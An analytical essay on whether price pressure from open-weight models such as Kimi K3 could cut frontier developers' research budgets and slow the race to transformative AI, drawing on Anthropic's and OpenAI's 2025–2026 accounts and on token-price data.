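# Commercial revenue and the financing of the race for transformative AI

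## The claim that cheap open models could starve the race

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable AI models and pay for the computing power partly by selling access to those models. In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Beijing company Moonshot AI released competitive models within eight days of one another. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* put their cost at a fraction of the leaders'. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched text ranking at roughly 40% lower cost. By the end of the month, Moonshot had published the model for anyone to download (Willison, 2026).

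If customers can buy almost the same thing for much less, the leading companies stand to earn less from each of them. Some people who follow the industry closely think this leaves less to spend on the next generation of models and so delays transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Others expect the money for those models to come from somewhere else.

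### What a frontier developer sells and what it spends

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, sell access by the token and by subscription. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and businesses that build on a model pay per million tokens they send in and per million they get back. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens in and $30 per million out for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, according to Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to use a developer's own app or coding tool. Plans for Claude and ChatGPT ran from about $20 to $200 a month, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, found that Moonshot's plans covered the same range.

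Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, lists researchers' pay, chips, data centres and electricity as costs. Computing costs have two parts, which respond very differently to sales. Research compute is computing power used for experiments and for training models. Serving compute, also called inference, is computing power used to answer customers' requests. In an example from Ben Thompson, the founder of Stratechery, it costs 50 cents to generate the tokens that bring in $1. Serving costs are then $50 million on revenue of $100 million and $50,000 on revenue of $100,000, while a $1 million research project costs $1 million in both cases.

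Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, which is 50% in Thompson's illustration. Gross profit has to cover research and most salaries, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose billions. Fast-growing companies also often quote run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. A developer with $2 billion of revenue in December has a run rate of $24 billion, even if its revenue for the whole year was only $15 billion.

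An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned, are public. According to *Open weights are quietly closing up*, dozens of companies host such models for paying customers, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier developers' price per token. Hosts have to pay for chips and power, but they have no training costs to recover and their rivals can offer the identical model, so competition pushes prices down towards the cost of serving.

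### Five conditions

People use the word "race" both for how fast the best models improve and for how intensely the companies or countries building them compete. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) argued that open models do not add to race dynamics. One commenter replied that people who say "race dynamics" often mean the speed of progress. Either can be high while the other is low. A dozen developers with small research budgets might compete hard for customers while the best models barely improve, and a rich monopolist might advance quickly with no close competitor.

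The starvation hypothesis is about speed. It holds that price pressure from open-weight models slows the race by cutting the money for research compute, and it needs five things to be true:

1. Open-weight models lower the prices that frontier developers can charge.
2. Lower prices cut the developers' gross profit.
3. Gross profit matters to research budgets.
4. Outside capital (money from shareholders, lenders, suppliers, a parent company or a state) does not fill the gap.
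5. Less money for research compute means slower progress at the frontier.

The argument fails if any one of its five conditions fails. For example, if developers sell so much more at the lower price that gross profit holds up, it doesn't matter how investors would have reacted to a fall. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. That is probably a little low, because the same bad news that cuts a developer's profit may also scare off the shareholders who could have replaced it. Most of the conditions are also matters of degree, so all five could hold and the delay could still be too small to matter.

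Open models do not have to win many customers to bring prices down. Patience (2026) makes this point about margins across the industry in *Edition 15*. *Open weights are quietly closing up* explains it with the theory of contestable markets, in which a credible option to switch keeps the incumbent's prices down even when few buyers use it. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their bills, as one would expect if the threat of switching were affecting prices.

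Thompson is sceptical. He thinks frontier prices were high in mid-2026 because computing power was scarce and demand exceeded supply, and he doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve. Kimi K3 reportedly uses many more tokens than Sol to reach an answer, which offsets some of the saving from its lower price per token. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Thompson's argument clears open models of much of the blame for any fall in prices, but developers would still be exposed to one. If scarcity is holding prices up, they will come down when chips become plentiful.

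His stronger reply is about volume. He writes that while training took more chips than inference, developers had to earn as much as possible from inference to help pay for the next training run. He now expects inference to grow much faster than training costs, because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) use so many tokens. He therefore expects developers to thrive on lower prices once they have enough compute.

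Moonshot and its Chinese peers have raised orders of magnitude less capital than the American developers, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 essay by Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself. Lambert nonetheless put the gap between open and closed models at three to five months; Mowshowitz's median guess was six. The small gap may be evidence that money matters less than people assume, but we can infer little from it about the cost of going first because, as Lambert also points out, catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method.

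### Where the money for research comes from

For a developer that rents its computing power, an accounting identity ties these conditions together:

research compute = gross profit − other operating costs + new equity + new debt − increase in cash

Other operating costs are everything except serving and research compute: staff, marketing, interest and taxes. New equity is money from selling shares, and new debt is borrowing minus repayments. Internal funding comes from the developer's own sales, while new equity and new debt are outside capital.

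An example with invented numbers shows how a price cut affects research spending. Suppose a developer takes in $30 billion, spends $15 billion on serving customers and $10 billion on other costs, raises $20 billion by selling shares, borrows $5 billion, and adds $5 billion to its bank balance. Its gross profit is $15 billion, which leaves 15 − 10 + 20 + 5 − 5 = $25 billion for research compute. Now cheap rivals force it to cut prices by 20%, and customers buy no more than before. Revenue falls to $24 billion while serving still costs $15 billion, so gross profit falls 40%, to $9 billion. Unless something else changes, spending on research compute falls 24%, to $19 billion.

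More generally, if the gross margin is *m* and prices fall by a fraction *d*, gross profit falls by *d/m* at constant volume. To recover the lost profit, the developer has to multiply its volume by *m*/(*m* − *d*), assuming the cost of serving each request is unchanged. In the example that factor is 0.5/0.3, or 67% more business. After the same price cut, a developer with a 90% margin would need only 29% more. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Big Technology, used that 90% figure to describe a world with two or three dominant labs. Thompson's hope of recovering the lost profit through volume is therefore much more plausible for a developer that starts with high margins than for one already pricing near cost.

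The identity does not determine how a developer responds to the missing $6 billion. It could sell more shares, borrow, run down its cash or cut staff, and continue its research as planned. People who disagree about whether cheap open models could starve the race mostly disagree about how easily a developer could do those things.

### Who holds which view

Lambert argues that strong open models reduce the margins closed developers can expect. In his view, this leaves the developers less profit to reinvest and lowers investors' estimates of what the companies will eventually be worth, so later funding rounds raise less. He writes that these effects together "will slow timelines to the most transformative AI models". He does not expect them to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies, and he thinks the delay is good for society because it allows more time to work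 out how to handle new capabilities.

He was expanding on a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In that much shorter post, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centres. As an OpenAI employee, Ball has an obvious interest in the idea that free competitors do harm, so it carries some weight that Lambert, who wants open models to flourish, thinks he is right about the economics. Mowshowitz agrees in part. He takes Ball's claim to be about the capabilities of the largest models, not about how widely people use AI, which open models clearly speed up. He thinks the loss of financial reward would probably be the dominant effect if a government forced developers to open their frontier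 models. None of the three estimates how long the delay would be.

The bypass hypothesis is the claim that outside capital funds the race whatever the margins on model sales. Its supporters can accept that open models lower prices and gross profit, but they think gross profit matters little to research budgets and outside capital will cover any shortfall. Stout (2026) comes close to this view in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, when replying to Ball. He observes that Linux replicates many functions of Windows and macOS for free, yet it became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business because companies that earned their money elsewhere in the industry gained from a free operating system. Baker similarly said that whatever lowers profits on models is good for chipmakers, power suppliers and cloud companies. Such companies might well pay to keep models improving even if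 the models earned nothing. Mowshowitz concedes the Android precedent but presumes that the same arrangement would not be financially viable at anything like the current level of AI investment.

Stout also argues that Ball's position is contradictory. If frontier models stay valuable, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers stop paying, they have judged the models not worth the price. This seems to overlook a third possibility, that customers might keep paying a premium for the best model, but a smaller one that might not cover the cost of the next.

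Ball thinks that if open-weight models dominate, the state may end up providing AI as public infrastructure, though he doesn't like the idea. When he worked in government, he recalls, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. If a state did pay on that scale, private investors could pull back because of low margins without slowing frontier development much.

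An intermediate view, between starvation and bypass, is that revenue matters mainly as evidence that persuades investors and lenders. Sales might cover only a small part of research costs and still determine whether investors and lenders fund the rest. Lambert's point about funding rounds fits this view, as does the observation in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the valuations OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for when they went public depended on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative.

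The sums involved make this position hard to dismiss. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion, about 42 times its revenue, according to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Investors were buying roughly 13% of a company with sales of some $20 billion a year. If they had valued the company at half as much, the same stake would have raised $55 billion less, a loss of more than twice OpenAI's annual revenue. If funding on this scale depends on expectations, shrinking margins could have no visible effect on research for some time, then a large one when a funding round disappoints.

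### The view that competition speeds the race up

Some people think open models would speed up progress, not slow it as Ball argues. onusoz replied sarcastically that nothing "decelerates progress as much as open sharing of knowledge and science". Mowshowitz, despite his agreement with Ball, calls the case for acceleration straightforward because open models let everyone build on everyone else's work, which he believes was important historically. Both are talking about how productive research is, so they are disputing the link from money to progress, since a smaller budget might achieve more if the ideas are free.

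A different argument, which jessicata makes with a small formal model, concerns how much developers want to spend rather than how much they can afford. Let *f(x)* be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost *x* to train. Suppose the best open model cost *x* and a single closed developer has a better one that cost *y*. Since customers can use the open model for free, they will pay only for the improvement, *f(y)* − *f(x)* a day. With *n* customers over *m* days, the developer earns *nm*(*f(y)* − *f(x)*), so its revenue falls as the open model improves.

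But consider a developer deciding whether to upgrade to a still better model that costs *z*. The extra revenue is *nm*(*f(z)* − *f(y)*), and *x* has dropped out. An open model that stays behind the developer's existing one makes the developer poorer without changing its reasons to upgrade. The result changes if the developer expects the open model to overtake its existing one on day *k*, reaching a level *x′* between *y* and *z*. Upgrading now brings in an extra

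*nk*(*f(z)* − *f(y)*) + *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f(z)* − *f(x′)*)

which is less than before, because *f(x′)* is greater than *f(y)*. In this model, then, jessicata concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it alone.

The same algebra helps explain why competition can still feel like a reason to move faster. The open rival makes upgrading worth less than it would otherwise have been, but a developer that does not upgrade earns nothing after day *k*, and executives may notice the second fact more than the first. As jessicata says, the model leaves out a good deal, including rivalry among several closed developers and the help that open models give to anyone training a closed one. One commenter added that founders tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so they may take a long time to slow their training runs when money becomes harder to make, and meanwhile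 the pressure to stay ahead speeds those runs up.

Another commenter argued that open models probably weaken companies' profit motive to race but can strengthen governments' strategic motive. A government that had considered itself too far behind to compete might decide that a serious AI programme was worth funding if its researchers learned from an open model and got close to the frontier.

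## What model sales pay for at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest sellers of access to AI models, and enough of their accounts became public in 2026 to supply figures for most terms in the funding identity. In 2025 neither company's sales came close to covering its costs. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was near break-even, while OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in.

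### Anthropic in 2025

The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on serving compute and $4.1 billion on research compute. These estimates imply a gross profit of $1.8 billion, a margin of 40%. That profit would have covered about 44% of the spending on research compute.

Anthropic also had staff and other costs, though, which came to $2.9 billion. In billions of dollars, the identity then reads

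4.1 = 1.8 − 2.9 + 5.2

where the last number is the outside capital that Anthropic used up, meaning new equity and new debt minus whatever it added to its cash.

Gross profit can't be traced to particular expenses, so the share of research compute it covered depends on how it is allocated. The 44% figure is the most generous, because it assigns all gross profit to research compute. If gross profit goes first to salaries and rent, which are hard to put off, nothing is left over and outside capital paid for all of the research compute. If it is spread proportionally across research compute and other costs, the share is 26%.

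The underlying numbers are second-hand. In December 2025, The Information reported Anthropic's "optimistic" projections and the 40% margin that Epoch AI used to calculate the cost of serving. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". The revenue figure does fit what Anthropic published later. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up 1,206% on the year before, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. That leaves about $2.0 billion for the final quarter of 2025, which is plausible for a company whose run-rate revenue reached $9 billion by the end of that year.

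### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, in October 2026, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute figures combine a first-half total from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) with compute spending as a share of each quarter's revenue, from *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. The first-quarter numbers were calculated by subtraction. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

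| 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.5 | 48% | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | 57% | −1.3 |

The compute figures don't separate research from serving, so they do not give us gross profit. They do put a floor under it. Even if Anthropic had done no research at all and spent the whole $18.8 billion on answering customers, its gross margin would have been 43%, already a little above the estimate for 2025. Since it did a great deal of research, the true margin must have been higher, perhaps much higher. (This assumes that the compute line holds nearly all the costs of serving. Fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude might sit elsewhere in the accounts.)

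The amount of research compute that sales didn't cover doesn't depend on how Anthropic's compute bill was split between serving and research. If Anthropic reclassified $1 billion of serving compute as research, its gross profit and its research compute would both rise by $1 billion, leaving the gap between them unchanged. After other costs, that gap is the operating loss of $1.3 billion, so sales paid for all but $1.3 billion of the research compute. Sales covered 73% of research compute if research took a quarter of the compute bill, 87% if it took half, and 89% if it took the 60% that Epoch AI's numbers imply for 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how labs allocate compute, which would narrow this range.

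These percentages use the strict way of counting, in which sales cover staff and other costs first. On the same basis, sales paid for none of Anthropic's research compute in 2025. That changed sharply within a year because revenue grew faster than compute spending. MarketWatch reports that compute and infrastructure spending rose 382% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which implies that Anthropic spent about $2.1 billion in the earlier quarter, or one and a half times that quarter's revenue. Revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year.

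Investors paid for most of the research Anthropic did in 2025, and the models it sold in 2026 came partly out of that research. Without the investors' money, Anthropic would presumably have had far less revenue in 2026. Its accounts therefore show that a frontier developer can eventually fund its own research, but not that it could reach that point without outside capital.

### How a small operating loss became a net loss of $104 billion

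Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, about 80 times its operating loss. Nearly all of the difference comes from how accountants treat convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through notes that convert into 5% of its shares, and the company's value then doubles from $200 billion to $400 billion. The notes are now worth $20 billion. If the company carries them at market value, it must record the $10 billion increase in its debt as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. The reported loss grows with the company's value until the notes convert. The debt then disappears, and the other shareholders own a smaller part of a more valuable business.

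That happened to Anthropic as its valuation climbed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that holders had in effect already converted the notes behind the first-half loss of about $80 billion. Anthropic lost another $23.3 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) correctly traces most of that loss to the notes. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes it largely to computing costs, but these totaled $9.9 billion for the quarter, well below revenue.

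The net loss is almost irrelevant to whether sales can pay for research. The conversion has a real cost for existing shareholders, but it doesn't reduce next year's research budget.

### Why the third quarter made a loss

Anthropic's only profitable quarter in seven was the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, although revenue rose by 47%. In the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes, Anthropic gives two main reasons for the loss. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals of computing capacity, which it says cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

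Short-term rental made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, so a modest premium over long-term prices was enough to turn a profit into a loss. Anthropic would have broken even if the same capacity had cost $4.43 billion at long-term prices, which corresponds to a premium of only 13%. If the premium was 50%, which seems compatible with "significantly more", Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra and would otherwise have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. The donation charge alone also exceeded the loss.

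So the return to losses mostly reflects a shortage of capacity, and is weak evidence that customers had stopped being willing to pay enough. Ben Thompson of Stratechery credits the same shortage with holding up the price of frontier models. Scarce chips apparently let a developer charge more, but also make it pay more for capacity it didn't book in advance. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term rentals with cheaper capacity of its own as it comes online, according to Nolan. Its gross margin should then recover if the rentals were for serving customers. If they were for research, Anthropic chose to run more experiments at a bad price, which a company short of money would be unlikely to do.

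### How much of its investors' money Anthropic has used

A company can make an operating loss without losing cash. Anthropic's share-based staff pay and donation charges count as expenses in its accounts but use no cash. Nolan reports that without them, Anthropic had an operating profit of roughly $2.2 billion in the second quarter (a 19% margin) and $2.5 billion in the third (15%). Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion, even though it made an operating loss of $693 million in that period.

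Pay in shares is arguably a form of outside capital. Employees accept shares in place of salary because they expect the shares to be valuable, and existing owners bear the cost because their stake gets smaller. If investors lost faith in Anthropic, its employees would probably want more of their pay in cash, which would shrink the adjusted margin just when the company could least afford it.

Even so, by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It has therefore used up about $10 billion of outside capital over its whole history, roughly what it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the terms of the identity, the increase in cash has been nearly as large as the new equity and new debt combined, so the two almost cancel. At the end of September, before it listed on the stock market, the company had $146.6 billion available, including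 short-term investments and an unused credit line.

Anthropic probably still needed the money. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure over the next two decades, and suppliers are unlikely to have signed such contracts with a company that had no cash. The cash also protects it against a fall in sales, which could come quickly. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for tokens as they use them, and Anthropic warns that "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht). Its net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, was about 900% in September. Customers who can increase their spending ninefold in a year can presumably also cut it quickly if another company offers a similar model for less.

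### OpenAI

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Ed Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. Zitron, a journalist, finds the company's finances "deeply concerning", but his opinion could have little effect on the line items.

| OpenAI ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
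| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

Cost of revenue is roughly the cost of serving customers. Subtracting it from revenue leaves OpenAI a 2025 gross profit of about $5.6 billion, a margin of 43%. Research and development spending includes researchers' pay as well as research compute. Of that spending, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. That looks about right. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, close to the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft across all expense categories.

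If $10.6 billion is a fair estimate of OpenAI's spending on research compute, its gross profit would have covered 53% of that on the generous count, compared with 44% at Anthropic. On the strict count, gross profit covered none of it at either company. OpenAI's marketing and administration alone cost $7.3 billion, more than its gross profit. The two companies therefore depended on outside capital to a similar degree in 2025, though OpenAI needed about four times as much.

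OpenAI is in this position because it decided to spend far more than it could earn and found people willing to finance the difference, not because sales were disappointing. Its 2025 revenue beat its own target, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion for the year needs to be read as carefully as Anthropic's. OpenAI recorded a $41.6 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in the year it became a for-profit company. It then assigned part of its total loss to other holders of stakes in the business. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better guide to how much research spending OpenAI could not cover from sales.

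OpenAI's revenue and losses both grew in 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, with adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. But OpenAI lost as much in those two quarters as in all of 2025, and at the third quarter's pace it would lose about $44 billion in a year. The adjusted figures also exclude pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The site also cautions that an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses.

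Compute spending alone is enough to keep OpenAI's costs above its revenue. Second-quarter revenue was 18% higher than first-quarter revenue, which implies that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and about $22 billion over the first nine months. If monthly revenue stays at September's level for the rest of the year, the annual total will be about $35 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute over the same year, not including staff pay.

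A small part of what OpenAI earns also comes from its own investors. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. If OpenAI booked all of that as revenue, two of its largest investors supplied about 9% of its sales. These may well be real purchases of a product both firms want, but if the firms lost confidence in OpenAI, they might cut their investment and their purchases together.

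### Traps in comparing the two

Dina notes that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer that books the sale gross reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while one that books it net reports $80 of revenue and no cost. Either way the developer ends up with $80, so its operating profit or loss is the same. The gap between Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion therefore probably overstates how much more Anthropic sells, but gross booking can't explain why one company was near break-even and the other was not.

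Run-rate revenue causes more confusion, because both companies have been growing so fast that it quickly exceeds booked revenue. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, write that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It booked only about $4.5 billion that year. Comparing its research spending for 2025 with the run rate at the end of the year would make sales look twice as large as they were. OpenAI told investors that it had ended September 2026 with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, but its sales for the whole quarter were running at only $40 billion a year. Run rates can also be contentious. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier.

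Serving people who use ChatGPT or Claude without paying costs money, and a company has some choice about where to record that cost. Recording it under cost of revenue lowers the gross margin, while recording it under marketing, on the theory that free use attracts paying customers, does not. It is unclear which OpenAI does. If, hypothetically, $2 billion of the $10.6 billion that OpenAI recorded as research payments to Microsoft really went to serving free users, gross profit would have been $3.6 billion and research compute $8.6 billion. Sales would then have covered 42% of research compute instead of 53%. If Anthropic's reported 40% margin left out the cost of free users, the estimate of 44% for 2025 is too high for the same reason.

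The operating result avoids most of these problems, because moving a cost from one line to another doesn't change the total. The next table therefore compares revenue with all operating costs. For OpenAI's third quarter, the table adds stock-based pay back to the adjusted costs.

| Company and period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating costs ($bn) | Revenue as share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 30% |
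| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 46% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 96% |

The claim that revenue funds the race was thus nearly true of Anthropic in 2026, but it was false of Anthropic a year earlier and has been false of OpenAI throughout. OpenAI's share is rising, but at the rate of the past two years it would take many more years to reach Anthropic's.

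### Whether sales can keep up with compute

Anthropic's position could easily worsen again, because its compute bill is growing so quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that compute spending has quadrupled annually at Anthropic and tripled annually at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures cover all compute, so some of the added spending pays for itself directly by serving more customers.

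If Anthropic's compute spending keeps quadrupling each year, or growing by about 41% a quarter, its revenue has to grow about as fast for compute to stay at the same share of sales. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, but Anthropic says in its prospectus that it does not expect to keep growing at comparable rates. OpenAI's tripling requires revenue growth of about 32% a quarter. Its revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, then by almost 50% in the third.

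The starvation hypothesis predicts that a developer would slow its spending to match its sales. In recent quarters, both companies have spent nearly everything that came in. Between the second and third quarters, adjusted operating costs rose by about $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue at OpenAI, and by a little over 90 cents at Anthropic. This is only one pair of quarters, and both companies also had reasons to buy compute that were unrelated to their latest sales.

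A fall in prices would affect the two research budgets differently. If customers had paid 10% less in the third quarter of 2026 and bought the same amount, Anthropic would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue and its operating loss would have quadrupled to about $2.3 billion. Its $146.6 billion of cash could have covered many such quarters, although part of that money is already committed. OpenAI would have lost only $1 billion of revenue, adding about 9% to its adjusted loss, but it would have needed outside capital to cover both that and the $10.9 billion it was already losing.

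## How open-weight models press on prices and income

The likelihood of a price fall of that size depends on what customers can buy instead. One option is an open-weight model from an independent host, such as DeepInfra, Fireworks, Cerebras or Groq (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025).

### From published weights to a lower price

Many buyers find these hosts through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers pay the posted price plus a small fee and can switch models by editing one string of text in their software (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026). If several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can choose between them on price or speed for each request (*Demand for LLMs*, 2025). A host that charges more than its competitors therefore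 loses business without any customer deciding to leave, which helps keep prices close to the cost of serving the model.

Buyers sort their work by difficulty. Gordon (2026) reports in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". Coinbase, a crypto exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor interviewed for the same article expected open models to eventually handle 95% of business queries, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

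Suppose a customer pays a closed developer $100 a month, $80 of it for routine work that an open model would do for $8. If the developer keeps its prices, it loses the $80 and keeps the $20 for work where the customer chooses on quality. To win the routine work back, it can't charge much more than $8. Either way, it loses most of its revenue from this customer. In practice, developers sell several models at different prices so that customers with simple work can switch to a cheaper model without leaving the developer. By November 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, but only $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

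Prices can also fall without anyone switching. The most a closed developer can charge for a task is roughly

price of the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality + cost of switching

Suppose an open model does a task for $1. Using a closed model instead saves $3 of an employee's time in checking the result, and switching to the open model would cost the customer the equivalent of 50 cents per task. The closed model's developer can therefore charge up to $4.50. If a better open model at the same price reduces the saving to $1, that limit falls to $2.50. A developer that cuts its price from $4.50 to $2.50 keeps every customer, and the open model's market share stays at zero, but revenue per task falls by 44%.

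*Open weights are quietly closing up* warns that the supply of new open models is shrinking. Meta no longer publishes the weights of its newest models, Alibaba increasingly offers its own only through a paid service, and the makers of Kimi and Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licences. The ceiling on prices holds only while someone keeps publishing good open models, which depends on how their makers pay for training.

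Large customers probably benefit most from the threat of switching, because they negotiate. According to Rijo, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the year to September 2026. Sacra reports that the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A buyer of that size may get a discount just by showing that it has tested Kimi. Some customers were already comparing models before K3 came out. One person quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

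### What a few months' lead is worth

A developer that stays ahead of open-weight models can charge for the difference in quality, so its premium depends on the length of its lead. In mid-2026 that lead was about four months, the middle of Nathan Lambert's estimated range.

The work of Zhang and colleagues can be used to put a rough price on such a lead. They assembled weekly data on 358 model versions sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026, and estimated how a version's capability and price affect its share of tokens. A version that is one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the share at the same price. Doubling a version's price reduces its share by a little under 40%.

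The models in use improved by about one standard deviation a year, so a four-month lead is worth about a third of a standard deviation. By these estimates, such a lead multiplies a model's share by 2.5 if it costs the same as its rival, or lets its developer charge about 3.8 times as much and get the same share. The actual price ratio was similar in July 2026, when Anthropic charged $50 for a million output tokens from Fable 5, 3.3 times the $15 that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3. The match may be partly luck, because Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimate of the effect of price is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. At the top of their range for that effect, a developer with a four-month lead can charge only 2.3 times as much for the same share.

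Leads are also worth more in some kinds of work than in others. By the same method, a four-month lead multiplies a model's share by about 2.7 in programming but only 1.2 in trivia. Prices should therefore hold up best at the top of the market, and Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that pattern in token prices from 2020 to 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices had no clear trend. This is partly because flagships are increasingly "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

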